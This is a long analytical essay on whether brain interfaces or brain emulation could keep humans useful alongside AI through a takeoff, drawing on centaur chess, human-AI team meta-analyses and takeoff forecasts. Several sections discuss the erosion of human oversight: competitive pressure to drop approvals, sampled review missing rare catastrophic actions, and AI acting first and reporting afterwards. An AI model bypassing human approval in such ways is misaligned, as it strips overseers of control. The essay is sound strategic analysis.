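*Cyborg periods: there will be multiple AI transitions*, a forum post from the ACS research group, divides the history of any field into three periods. In the human period, people are much more capable than AI. In the cyborg period, people working with AI outperform either people or AI alone. In the AI period, AI alone does about as well as AI with people. Fields enter these periods at different times. Some may never reach the AI period, and in others the cyborg period may be very short or missing.

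The post suggests measuring the change by how someone with $1,000 for a project should divide it between people and AI. By that measure, the human contribution ends when the best plan is to spend all of it on AI.

Adding a person can make an AI system worse if the system can't recognise bad advice. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions and a person objects to ten of them, rightly in one case and wrongly in nine. Always following the person would correct one mistake and add nine, while always ignoring them would leave one mistake uncorrected. To gain from the person, the system has to pick out the one good objection, which may be about as hard as making the right decision in the first place. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists other things a joint system would need to work out, such as which partner is more competent at each task and what only one of them knows.

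### What happened in chess

Chess has been through all three periods. In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion. The next year, in León, Spain, Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match where both could use a computer. A month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess, but the match with computers ended 3–3, as Kasparov (2010) recalls in *The Chess Master and the Computer*. His advantage had been tactical calculation, which the computers did for both players. This one short match suggests that people become more alike in ability when they use the same AI.

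In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any mixture of people and computers. Teams of people and computers beat Hydra, a machine built specially for chess. The winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who used four chess programs on three computers, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). In the final they beat a team led by a grandmaster. Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill in directing the computers to examine positions very deeply, and thought that a good process had let them beat stronger players and faster machines.

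ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* reports that a team running Hydra won the second freestyle tournament, holding off a team of people and computers in the last round. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, a University at Buffalo study, used Stockfish 4, a stronger program from 2013, to compare 850 performances from the eight freestyle events of 2005 to 2008 with about as many by computers playing alone in the same years. Freestyle teams had 85 of the 100 best scores for choosing the move Stockfish preferred, but slightly under half of the best scores for keeping errors small. Even in those years, whether people improved the play depended on the measure.

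Teams of a person and a computer playing chess together, usually called "centaurs", were still winning in 2014, when Anson Williams and his helpers finished first of 30 in a two-month event (The Week in Chess, *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*). In December 2017, DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself and beat a world-champion program after less than 24 hours of training. The economics blog Marginal Revolution concluded in *The Age of the Centaur is Over* (2017) that the human "now adds absolutely nothing" to such teams.

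In centaur chess, one of the human's jobs was to choose between programs that gave conflicting advice. A program can now do that too. AI researcher Zahavy and his colleagues combined up to ten systems with different strategies, and the combination played better than AlphaZero alone, according to Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024).

Correspondence chess gives people the best chance to contribute, because players have days for each move and may use any program they like. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, explains in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) how he used to beat opponents who had the same programs. In one game he steered towards a winning endgame that was too far ahead for the programs of the time to find the win. In 2017 he beat the Russian champion with a new opening move that he devised himself and then checked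 by computer. Once programs based on neural networks arrived, such chances nearly disappeared. He won the world title with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from a clerical error.

The next final ran from 2022 to 2025 and had 126 draws and ten wins. All ten wins resulted from one player's death, and ten of his opponents shared the title (Tani, 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*).

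These draws don't prove that people add nothing, because perfect play may always lead to a draw and the final included no program playing alone. *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*, a forum post, suggests with low confidence that people still help by telling the program which openings to analyse. If so, the help no longer gives any of the best players an advantage over the others.

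Kasparov thought chess matches between people and computers held little interest after 2004 because the computers had become too strong. Counting from then until AlphaZero in 2017, people stayed useful as partners for at most 13 years after they stopped being serious opponents. In Go, the interval was about a year. Lee Sedol took one game from AlphaGo in 2016, and a later version beat Ke Jie without losing a game in 2017. *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) reports Gwern's argument that no human-machine combination will stay useful for more than ten years. A reader objected that chess and Go have a limited set of moves and no hidden information, unlike most human work. Gwern replied that admirers of human-computer chess had generalised from it first.

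### Experiments on people working with AI

Outside games, most evidence comes from experiments that compare people using AI with people working alone. A minority also test the AI alone, which is the only way to find out whether the person adds anything. A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and two colleagues pooled 370 measured effects from 106 experiments that included this test. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was better.

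*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that combining people with AI reduced performance in making decisions and improved it in creating content. It also reports that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect, which left open whether combining people with newer AI would work better.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, revisited the question using experiments on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier set. They found 1,955 effects in 420 papers and measured each as g, the difference between two averages in units of the standard deviation.

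| Comparison | 2024 meta-analysis | 2026 meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a g of +0.53 means that the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. A g of −0.35 means that the average human-AI combination beats only about 36% of the results from whichever of the two does better alone. The −0.35 estimate comes from just 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI by itself. Removing eight outliers shrinks it to −0.20, which is still clearly negative.

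AI systems did most of the work for the 2026 study, including searching for papers and extracting data. Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers at each stage. They also included only peer-reviewed papers, so many experiments probably used AI weaker than the best systems of late 2026. Stronger AI would raise the standard that the human-AI combination has to meet. The results also vary so much between experiments that the average predicts little about any one job.

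Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. If that result holds up, it favours giving the person a separate job over blending their judgement with the AI's, as most plans for merging suggest doing. Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory, and it can't show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

A merged human would also have years to learn when to trust the AI, unlike the typical volunteer. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, examined the 74 studies behind the 2024 results and found that the typical study gave people one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only ten studies gave that feedback in any condition. In those, combinations did slightly better than the better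 partner alone (+0.12), while without feedback they did worse (−0.17). The estimate was +0.30 when people received both feedback and explanations from the AI, and −0.31 when they received only explanations.

The positive estimates are too uncertain to rule out zero, and none of the studies deliberately varied feedback. Still, this is the best evidence that short experiments understate what a practised partner could do. In three studies with detailed data, Berger and colleagues also found that people learned to defer to the AI when it was better and they had useful signals to judge by. That would stop a merged human from making the system worse, but to improve it, the person would still have to know something the AI didn't.

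### The pressure to remove people

Suppose two companies offer the same service, and one of them has a person approve 1% of the work. If AI is 30 times as fast as people, the company with the human check takes about 29% longer than its rival. If AI is 1,000 times as fast, it takes 11 times as long. Customers might accept the first delay to get a human check, but few would accept the second. As AI gets faster, the check puts the company further behind its rival, even if people value the check as much as before.

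A company under this pressure can remove its staff gradually, by asking them to approve batches instead of single items, then samples, and finally only the cases another AI has flagged. Something similar may already be happening in AI research, where human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic and Claude's share of leading roles has grown quickly.

Economists might reply, citing the principle of comparative advantage, that even a worker who is worse than the AI at everything can be worth employing, because the AI's time is limited and it should concentrate on what it does best. This assumes that the worker produces more than is lost in coordinating with them. The AI could spend more time briefing, waiting for and checking a person than that person saves it.

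Competitive pressure would also act on merged humans. When speed matters, someone whose AI pauses for their agreement would lose to someone whose AI acts first and reports afterwards. The merged humans who competed best would be those who took the least part in their AI's decisions, which also leads to Shulman's conclusion that merged humans would in effect become AI systems.

Competitive pressure doesn't always decide what people do. OpenAI accepted delays when it stopped some training in 2026, and spectators still watch people play chess although a cheap program would beat the players. People keep their role most easily where others value human participation for itself, as in sport, or where everyone has to follow the same rule.

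### A few important decisions

Supporters of human oversight can answer that a person needs to take part only at a few points. Someone could ask for a plan to cure a disease, check and approve it, and leave the AI to carry it out. If the AI needs 30 days and the person spends three hours on decisions, they add about 0.4% to the total time. A rival that removed the person would be only slightly faster, and might lose a lot if the person would have stopped a disastrous plan.

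People can also check samples of an AI's actions. Suppose reviewers look at 1% of a million actions. If the AI does something harmful once in every thousand actions, they should see it about ten times and can correct the behavior. If it does something terrible only once, they have a 1% chance of catching it, so they would need to know in advance which actions are dangerous enough to require approval.

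This argument works well for the early part of takeoff, but it weakens as AI gets faster, because the same three hours add about 40% to a job that takes the AI seven hours. People could keep pace by approving larger pieces of work each time, but they would understand less of what they approved, and eventually their approval would improve the result only by luck.

A person can do all of this without a brain interface, by reading a plan on a screen and approving it with a keyboard. In the example above, a perfect interface would save about an hour and a half. It would help more if it let the person understand a plan they could not follow by reading, but nobody has built a device that does this.

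### Supplying the goals

McCaleb suggested in *We have to Upgrade* that people might become "something like the amygdala of the neo-neo-cortex". The amygdala is a small brain region that helps produce fear and other emotions. It does little of the brain's reasoning but affects the goals that reasoning serves. People could have the same role in a much larger mind, supplying the desires while AI worked out how to satisfy them.

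This idea is attractive because it doesn't require people to be fast or clever. An AI could surpass every person at engineering and still have to ask a particular person what they want, because that person is the authority on it. *Cyborg periods* accepts a version of this even for the AI period. It says that people's preferences and feedback remain a very valuable part of the system if AI is well aligned, but leaves open whether to call that a cyborg period.

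McCaleb's picture depends on the AI being aligned, though he expects alignment to be very hard and unstable. The amygdala influences the cortex because the two evolved together and cannot separate, whereas an AI would attend to human wishes only if its developers had succeeded in making it do so. An aligned AI could learn what people want by asking them, but connecting a misaligned AI to people's brains would give it no reason to obey them.

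An interface might still detect preferences that people find hard to put into words, which is the best argument for needing one here. But people's first reactions often differ from what they would want after thinking, and how a choice is framed can change their answer. An interface would deliver the first reaction sooner without doing the thinking. If the interface could also write to the brain, the AI might change the wishes it was supposed to follow. Expressing goals through a screen is slower, but that would rarely matter because goals don't need updating every second.

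### Law and ownership

People might also keep their place in a joined system through rights that don't depend on ability. A seven-year-old can own shares in a factory without being able to work there. Shareholders routinely profit from companies whose work they don't understand, and the managers still answer to them. If the law continues to treat AI as property, its owners could keep their income and the final say even if they think much more slowly than the AI.

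A law could go further and require a person's signature on certain decisions. The signer would then be relevant even by the strict standard of performance, because the system could not lawfully act without them. If the law applied to every company in a country, it would also remove the advantage of dropping the human step there, though companies elsewhere could still work faster without it.

Neither arrangement needs a brain interface, since shareholders have the same legal rights whether they use a screen or an implant. Ownership also isn't evidence that merging works, because an owner could be rich and powerful while adding nothing to the system's performance.

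This kind of security is only as strong as the institutions that enforce it. Courts, police and governments depend on people's work and cooperation, which gives ordinary people some power over them. If AI did that work, whoever controlled the AI would depend much less on anyone else's consent, and other people's property would be safe only while the controllers chose to respect it. *The future will be weirder than that*, another forum post, argues that nobody has yet described a world after AGI in which current law still applies, even assuming alignment is solved.

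## How long a takeoff would have to be

Law and ownership can keep people in charge of AI, but merged humans will be useful only if the interface exists while people still have something to add. If AI does the thinking ten times as fast, a programme that would need 15 years at today's pace takes about 4 years if a fifth of the original time is waiting, and about 8 years if half of it is. It is hard to say whether takeoff will last that long, partly because forecasters measure different things when they use the word "takeoff".

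### What forecasters measure

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom measured takeoff from the first machine with human-level intelligence to a radically superintelligent one. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, he called a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely but couldn't rule out a slow one.

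His argument starts from a simple equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort going into making a system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom applied the equation to people too. Better diet and public health bring steeply diminishing returns. Genetic enhancement would get easier as the methods improved, but each generation would still need time to grow up. An AI system, unlike a person, can supply the effort itself. Bostrom called the point where the system supplies most of the effort the crossover, and he expected progress to speed up sharply from there.

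The summary's author doubts that the crossover would follow soon after human-level AI, and uses Google as an example. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, they save 0.05% of their time, so Google's next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. A product has to take over most of its makers' work before improvements to it substantially speed up the next ones.

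In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy has grown in living memory. Christiano expected a slow takeoff but gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

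The definition can mislead, because AI may improve steadily for years before it noticeably raises world output. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* illustrates this by splitting the economy into AI and everything else. Suppose AI produces 1% of output and quadruples every year, while the rest grows by 3%. Total output rises by 6% in the first year and 14% in the second, and in the fourth it more than doubles. No four-year doubling comes first, so Christiano's test counts this as a fast takeoff, although the AI sector grew at the same rate throughout. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* lists his test among several uses of GDP that its author rejects or would at least qualify.

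Slumps in output also cause problems. AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo considered the 300 years after 1300, when world output doubled although it had not doubled in the previous 1,200 years. This resembles a fast takeoff stretched over centuries. He didn't count it because output had already doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200, and it fell between 1100 and 1300.

The economic measure is of limited use to interface companies. They need to know how long AI will stay close enough to human ability for people to contribute, which depends more on what AI can do than on how widely the economy has adopted it.

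In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. His best guess was that the second AI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first, though he found anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. Effective compute is the computation used in training multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. He then simulated how quickly companies would close the gap by spending more, buying better chips and improving their software.

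His estimate changed a good deal as he added detail:

- A simple calculation, with no help from AI, gave 8 years.
- Modelling human investment more carefully, with its bottlenecks, gave about 12.
- Letting AI automate part of the research and the wider economy brought the figure down to about 5.
- Drawing the uncertain inputs at random, instead of using a best guess for each, gave a median of about 4.
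- Allowing for the chance that AI research is easier to automate than other work gave about 3.

So three years is the estimate even for a gradual takeoff. Davidson expected superintelligence less than a year after that, because AI able to do all cognitive work would increase the effort going into AI software more than tenfold. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* objects to calling this "slow" and compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which rises smoothly but steeply.

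The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, starts and ends its measurement later. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) covers the time from an automated coder (AI that does all of a company's coding) to superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks). The length of this period depends heavily on research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. If AI's taste improves faster than good ideas get harder to find, each improvement comes sooner than the last, even without more chips. With inputs chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, that happens in 38% of the simulations, and the median time from automated coder to superintelligence is 5 years. Lifland and his colleague Kokotajlo both think the real time would be shorter than the model implies, with medians of 2 and 1.5 years respectively.

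The group also now expects takeoff to begin later. Its 2025 model puts full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later than its previous one did, largely because it assumes that AI speeds up research less before that point. The previous model accompanied *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how takeoff might go. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that the story's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing, but that this median had moved later by the time they published. A rough calculation in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives about a 20% chance that the software loop would run faster than the *AI 2027* team's median forecast.

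| Forecast | Starts with | Ends with | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's slow takeoff | Human-level AI | Radical superintelligence | Decades or centuries |
| Christiano's slow takeoff | World output doubling in four years | World output doubling in one | A few years |
| Davidson, gradual stage | AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI that could do all of them | Median 2.9 years; 0.8 to 12.5 in the middle 80% of simulations |
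| Davidson, final stage | AI that can do all cognitive tasks | AI far better than people at them | Under a year |
| Lifland and Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Superintelligence | Medians of 2 and 1.5 years |

Bostrom would call all but the first of these moderate. The last two rows are closest to the takeoff that matters for merged humans, the period from when AI roughly matches human researchers to when it far exceeds them.

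Some forecasts are far shorter. *Foom & Doom 1* argues that today's language models will never become superintelligent, but that a different kind of AI, which learns more as the human brain does, eventually will. It predicts that once this kind of AI does anything impressive, researchers will need only about 0 to 30 person-years of work to reach superintelligence, which thirty people could do within a year. The prediction is based on the view that the human cortex runs one fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has yet worked out. The algorithm may well exist, but nobody can check an estimate of how much work it would take to finish it.

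### When the interface would arrive

Suppose interface companies start using AI researchers on the day takeoff begins, with all 15 years of work still to do. The table compares their two possible arrival dates with three lengths of takeoff.

| Takeoff lasts | A fifth of the work is waiting (4.2 years) | Half of the work is waiting (8.3 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.2 years too late | 7.3 years too late |
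| 3 years | 1.2 years too late | 5.3 years too late |
| 10 years | 5.8 years to spare | 1.7 years to spare |

In a one-year takeoff, cutting the waiting wouldn't be enough, because the thinking alone would take 18 months at ten times today's speed. In a two-year takeoff, which is Lifland's median, companies would have to cut the waiting to under about 4% of the programme, or less than seven months in total. One round of animal tests and human trials would probably take longer than that.

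These results depend mainly on two guesses, the share of waiting and the 15 years of remaining work, and much less on the speed of the AI.

The table also assumes that interface companies get the new AI immediately. But an AI company could keep its best system for its own research for a while, since chips used for neuroscience can't be used to improve AI at the same time. If interface companies had to wait six months for access, every arrival date would be six months later.

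### Starting the clock earlier

Interface companies are already working, and AI will probably speed them up somewhat before it can match human researchers. Davidson's median of about three years for the gradual stage gives an idea of how much time this might add. The next table shows how long the same programme would still take after takeoff begins, depending on what companies do beforehand.

| Work done before takeoff | Time left, a fifth waiting | Time left, half waiting |
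|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 years | 8.3 years |
| Three years at today's pace | 3.4 years | 6.6 years |
| Three years, with AI making the thinking three times as fast | 2.4 years | 5.8 years |
| Ten years at today's pace | 1.4 years | 2.8 years |

An early start helps, but three years isn't enough for a two-year takeoff in either column. Ten years would be enough in the first column but not the second.

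The kind of work done before takeoff matters as much as the amount. A year of follow-up saves a full year later, but a year of design work saves only about five weeks, because AI would do the design work ten times as fast.

### How long merged humans would stay ahead

Arriving in time isn't enough, because AI keeps improving after the interface arrives. Suppose that on the first day merged humans perform M times as well as AI alone, that their performance grows at a rate g_H, and that AI's grows at g_A. The AI catches up when

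M × e^(g_H × t) = e^(g_A × t)

which gives

relevance window = ln M / (g_A − g_H)

If the AI's performance doubles every 4 months and merged humans don't improve at all, the window looks like this:

- With M at 10, it lasts about 13 months.
- With M at 2, it lasts 4 months.
- With M at 100, it lasts about 27 months.

If the AI doubles only once a year, the three windows are about 40, 12 and 80 months. A much better interface adds surprisingly little time, since each further tenfold advantage adds the same 13 months at the faster doubling rate, or 40 at the yearly one. An M of 10 is also generous, since a perfect interface only doubled the person's speed in the earlier example of an hour's work with AI.

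Merged humans would improve as well, but probably slowly. If their performance doubled every six years, roughly the pace at which electrode counts have grown, the 13-month window would become 14 months and the 40-month window about 48. To keep up permanently, merged humans would have to improve at least as fast as the AI (g_H ≥ g_A). With two years of unavoidable waiting between device generations, each new device would have to make merged humans 4 times better if the AI's performance doubles every year, and 64 times better if it doubles every 4 months. Companies could overlap the generations, but they would then learn less from each one.

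The doubling times here are illustrations. Published doubling times of about four months usually measure the length of tasks AI can complete at a set success rate, such as 50%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. AI that can handle eight-hour tasks instead of four-hour ones isn't necessarily twice as good at what a merged human does. It might be much more than twice as good if people used to be needed for the longer tasks, or barely better if it only makes fewer mistakes. Nobody has measured how well merged humans perform against AI alone, so M and both growth rates are unknown.

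*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He thinks a million-fold rise in effective compute, or about six years of progress at recent rates, might allow a company to run 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each thinking 4 times as fast and considerably more capable. A company that began with 30,000 of them at 30 times human speed would end up with 30 million at 120 times. A person who has to do 1% of a job would then need to make the result about 2.2 times as valuable to be worth the delay, up from about 1.3 times. That counts only the change in speed, and the person would also be judging the work of much more capable researchers.

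### How the arrival date and the window combine

The two calculations are connected, because a short takeoff means a high g_A. Suppose, arbitrarily, that AI "far exceeds" human researchers once it is 1,000 times as good as it was at the start of takeoff. If AI improves at a steady rate, a one-year takeoff implies a doubling about every five weeks. Merged humans who were 10 times as good as the first AI researchers would then lose their lead after four months. Shulman's "weeks or months" is about what the formula gives for a takeoff that short. In a ten-year takeoff, the same lead would last 40 months.

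In both cases the lead lasts for the first third of the takeoff, whether or not the interface exists yet. An interface that takes 4.2 years to build is therefore useful only if takeoff lasts more than 12.6 years. The next table gives the shortest takeoff in which merged humans would ever be ahead.

| Merged humans compared with the first AI researchers | Interface takes 4.2 years | Interface takes 8.3 years |
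|---|---|---|
| 2 times as good | 42 years | 83 years |
| 10 times as good | 13 years | 25 years |
| 100 times as good | 6 years | 12 years |
| 1,000 times as good | 4 years | 8 years |

By this measure, even a ten-year takeoff would be too short for a device that made people 10 times as good as the first AI researchers, unless companies had done much of the work in advance.

The table relies heavily on the assumption that merged humans gain nothing when the AI gets better. That is roughly right if every result has to wait for the person, since a faster AI then spends more of its time waiting. But it is wrong if the person multiplies whatever the AI can do. Someone whose judgement made any AI's work 10 times as valuable would still do so after the next upgrade, and the window would never close. If the person instead adds a fixed amount, a joined system that began 10 times as good as AI alone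 would be 1.9 times as good once the AI had improved tenfold, and 1.09 times as good after a hundredfold improvement. The lead would never reverse, but it would eventually become too small to justify involving the person.

Chess is the best evidence on whether human help multiplies an AI's performance by a fixed factor. The human contribution shrank as chess programs improved, which rules out a fixed multiplier in chess. It doesn't show whether a person who supplies goals or knows things the AI can't find out would lose value in the same way.

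### Why a slow takeoff might not stay slow

The essay *Composable latent spaces BCIs modular minds* (2023) is one of the fuller arguments that merging with AI could work because takeoff will be slow. It predicts that companies will run out of money for ever larger training runs. GPT-4 had cost at least $100 million to train and a successor would probably cost more than $1 billion, so only the largest technology companies could pay for another tenfold increase, and only governments for the one after that. AI would then spread gradually, as electricity did. Self-improvement would also be slow, because an AI would have to train its successor, which would take a lot of compute and time. The essay puts working brain-computer interfaces within a few decades and treats the brain as fairly easy to connect. It argues that brains and large neural networks represent the world in similar ways, so a simple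 translation between them might be enough if an interface had the bandwidth.

A reader replied that such a takeoff is slow only while AI can't do open-ended research on its own. The reader argued that the human brain is very slow, so an AI that thinks 20 to 100 times as fast could do at least that many years of research in its first year. Better algorithms found in that year might raise its speed to 1,000 times that of a human, and new chips designed for the purpose might raise it to between 10,000 and a million times. One to four years after the first AI able to do research alone, an AI civilisation could have done a million years of thinking. The argument doesn't require AI to be cleverer than people. According to the reader, the only ways to avoid this outcome would be to stop AI from acting independently anywhere in the world, or to give some humans a similar speed first.

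Another reader objected that a single fast thinker should be compared with all of humanity, which does a lot of research in parallel. The first reader replied that perhaps 100,000 to a million people matter for scientific progress, and that existing chips could probably run that many copies of an AI. This reader also said the main obstacle would be chip factory capacity, and described the numbers as a plausible lower bound on what AI could do, not a prediction of what it will do.

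The reader's figures count years of thinking, which isn't the same as progress. Davidson and Houlden expected 900 times as much thinking to make software research only about 8 times as fast. New chips also need factories, which take years to build, and an AI that had done a million years of thinking would still have no data on what an implant does to people after ten years. The main point holds with smaller numbers, however, because an eightfold jump in the pace of software research is enough to turn a gradual takeoff into a fast one within months. Davidson similarly forecasts about three years of gradual change, followed by less than one year to superintelligence.

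Because the slow part of a takeoff comes first, interface companies get most of their calendar time while AI is still too weak to do much of their work, and the strongest help comes just as time runs out. The essay's dates have the same problem. If interfaces need a few decades, the slow period has to last that long, and the essay's reason for expecting this was that AI would contribute little to its own development. By August 2026, Claude was already leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development, under human supervision.

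### Cyborg horses

Yudkowsky and Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go further in the online material for If Anyone Builds It. They think no realistic head start for augmentation would be enough, because the hard part of augmentation is so much harder than the hard part of AI. They compare merging humans with machines to building a cyborg horse to race the 1908 Model T, and say the horse's builders would lose even if they started 2 to 20 years before the first mass-market car.

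The comparison assumes that the two technologies are that far apart in difficulty, which the tables above only partly support. They suggest that a ten-year head start could be enough to deliver an interface during a fairly short takeoff, at least in the more favourable case. A head start does much less to help merged humans keep up with AI. They would need either an enormous advantage on the first day or the ability to improve as fast as AI does, and no known interface offers either. The racing analogy holds up well as a claim about permanent equality.

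The comparison with horses is less informative about temporary help. Horses kept ploughing fields for decades after 1908 because early motor vehicles were poor at it. Augmented people might similarly keep some kinds of work for a while after AI surpasses them overall. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves want humans to augment their intelligence so that smarter people can help find a way out of the problem.

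### If takeoff is long or interfaces come early

A takeoff could be long if a shortage of chips for experiments, or research that gets harder faster than AI gets better at it, keeps the software loop from speeding up. The AI researchers Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software-only acceleration would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms, whereas *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* forecasts that it would last for at least several factors of ten. The writer Kevin Kelly argues more generally that faster thinking can't speed up progress much because slower processes soon limit it.

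Bostrom's case for a quick takeoff also relied partly on easy gains available to an AI once it reached human level, such as reading the whole internet or running on much more hardware. *Superintelligence 6* argues in reply that any project would probably have used up such gains before that point. That looks right for today's language models, which companies train on much of the internet and on as many chips as they can get.

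Davidson's simulations give a rough idea of the odds. The gradual stage lasted more than 4.2 years in a fifth to a half of them, and more than 8.3 years in a tenth to a fifth. He also found that takeoff tends to be slower if human-level AI is harder to build. Difficult research would therefore help interface companies by both delaying takeoff and lengthening it. Governments or AI companies could also lengthen it deliberately.

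The other hope is that interfaces mature before takeoff begins. *Foom & Doom 1* offers a guess that human-level AI is probably 5 to 25 years away. If that is right, a 15-year interface programme might well finish first without any help from AI. But the paper also predicts an extremely sharp takeoff, so merged humans who were present at the start might be useful for only a few months, or less. They would have their best chance to matter before takeoff, when they could work on making the first human-level AI safe. That chance depends almost entirely on whether an interface can make a healthy person better at research, which nobody has yet shown.

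## Copying a brain into software to escape its limits

Whole brain emulation would free a mind from the limits of slow neurons and skull size, because better chips and algorithms could speed up an emulated mind as they speed up AI. This is one reason Shulman rates emulation above brain interfaces.

### What software would add

Operators could copy an emulated mind mid-thought, rerun the same thought exactly, or test a change on one copy and leave another alone. Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* lists these advantages, along with hardware that could grow larger than a skull. Nick Bostrom wrote in The Conversation that emulation would take very sophisticated technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough.

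Extra speed would make it easier to justify keeping a person involved. In the earlier example, a person who does 1% of a job alongside AI 1,000 times as fast has to make the result 11 times as valuable. If that person thought five times as fast, the result would only have to be 3 times as valuable. Emulated people could also keep improving without new implants or surgery. In the formula for the relevance window, their growth rate g_H could rise towards the AI's rate g_A, which would make the window much longer.

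### Scanning a brain and tracing its wiring

A brain emulation reproduces the processes inside the brain that cause a person's behaviour, so a program that only imitates the behaviour doesn't count as one. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. The model could reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would either find the memory or report that it had none.

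To copy a brain into software, researchers would have to scan it, reconstruct its wiring, model how its neurons work and learn, and then run and check the model. They would also need recordings of living brains to set the model's parameters. The table shows how far this work has come.

| Animal | Neurons | Most recorded at once | Wiring mapped | Most complete models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | About half | All, in about ten worms | Basic movement |
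| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Tens of thousands | All | Whole brain, with a few behaviours |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 million | 0.2% | Pieces of cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | Hundreds | Less than a millionth | All neurons, with guessed wiring |

To scan a dead brain, researchers preserve it chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. In April 2025 a team released a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, containing half a billion synapses, after seven years of work, according to the Allen Institute. Imaging a similar volume of human cortex produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Imaging a whole human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would produce more than a million times as much.

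Software then traces each neuron through the images, and people correct its mistakes. In the human sample, corrections took experts more than three and a half hours per neuron, and they had corrected only 104 of about 16,000 cells when the team released the data. Mapping is much further along in the fly. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a map of the fly's entire nervous system, published in *Nature* in June 2026, that shows how the central nervous system interacts with the rest of the body.

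The cost of mapping a brain is falling quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping a whole mouse brain would take up to 17 years. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, and correcting the tracing by hand another $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), thinks that about five years and $100 million might now be enough, partly because researchers can swell brain tissue to twenty times its size, which makes synapses visible under ordinary light microscopes. They can also tag each neuron with its own combination of proteins, and a Google program called PATHFINDER cuts the human checking about 80-fold. Mapping a human brain for $1 billion would still require cutting the cost to about one cent per neuron, compared with about $100 for flies.

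### Modelling the neurons and checking the result

A wiring map doesn't show how strongly each neuron responds to its inputs, so modellers need recordings of living brains too. In a mouse, scattered light limits microscopes to the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres of the brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues see no foreseeable way to record all of its neurons at once. They propose learning how wiring and proteins determine activity in worms, fish and flies, then using what they learn to predict activity in larger brains. Schons calls this approach speculative.

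The best-known recent demonstration is a virtual fly. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (Eon Systems, 2026) describes linking a model of 140,000 neurons and about 50 million connections to a simulated body with 87 joints. The fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats. However, Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly a few neurons affect turning and walking speed, and separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The model doesn't learn or get hungry, and what the fly sees barely affects what it does. The engineers warn against treating it as proof that wiring alone can produce all of a fly's behaviour.

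Researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, roughly the number in a human brain, on about 14,000 graphics chips. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. The Fudan team estimated the wiring from a scan of one member's brain, at a resolution far too coarse to show individual cells. The simulation was a useful test of computing capacity, but it didn't emulate his brain.

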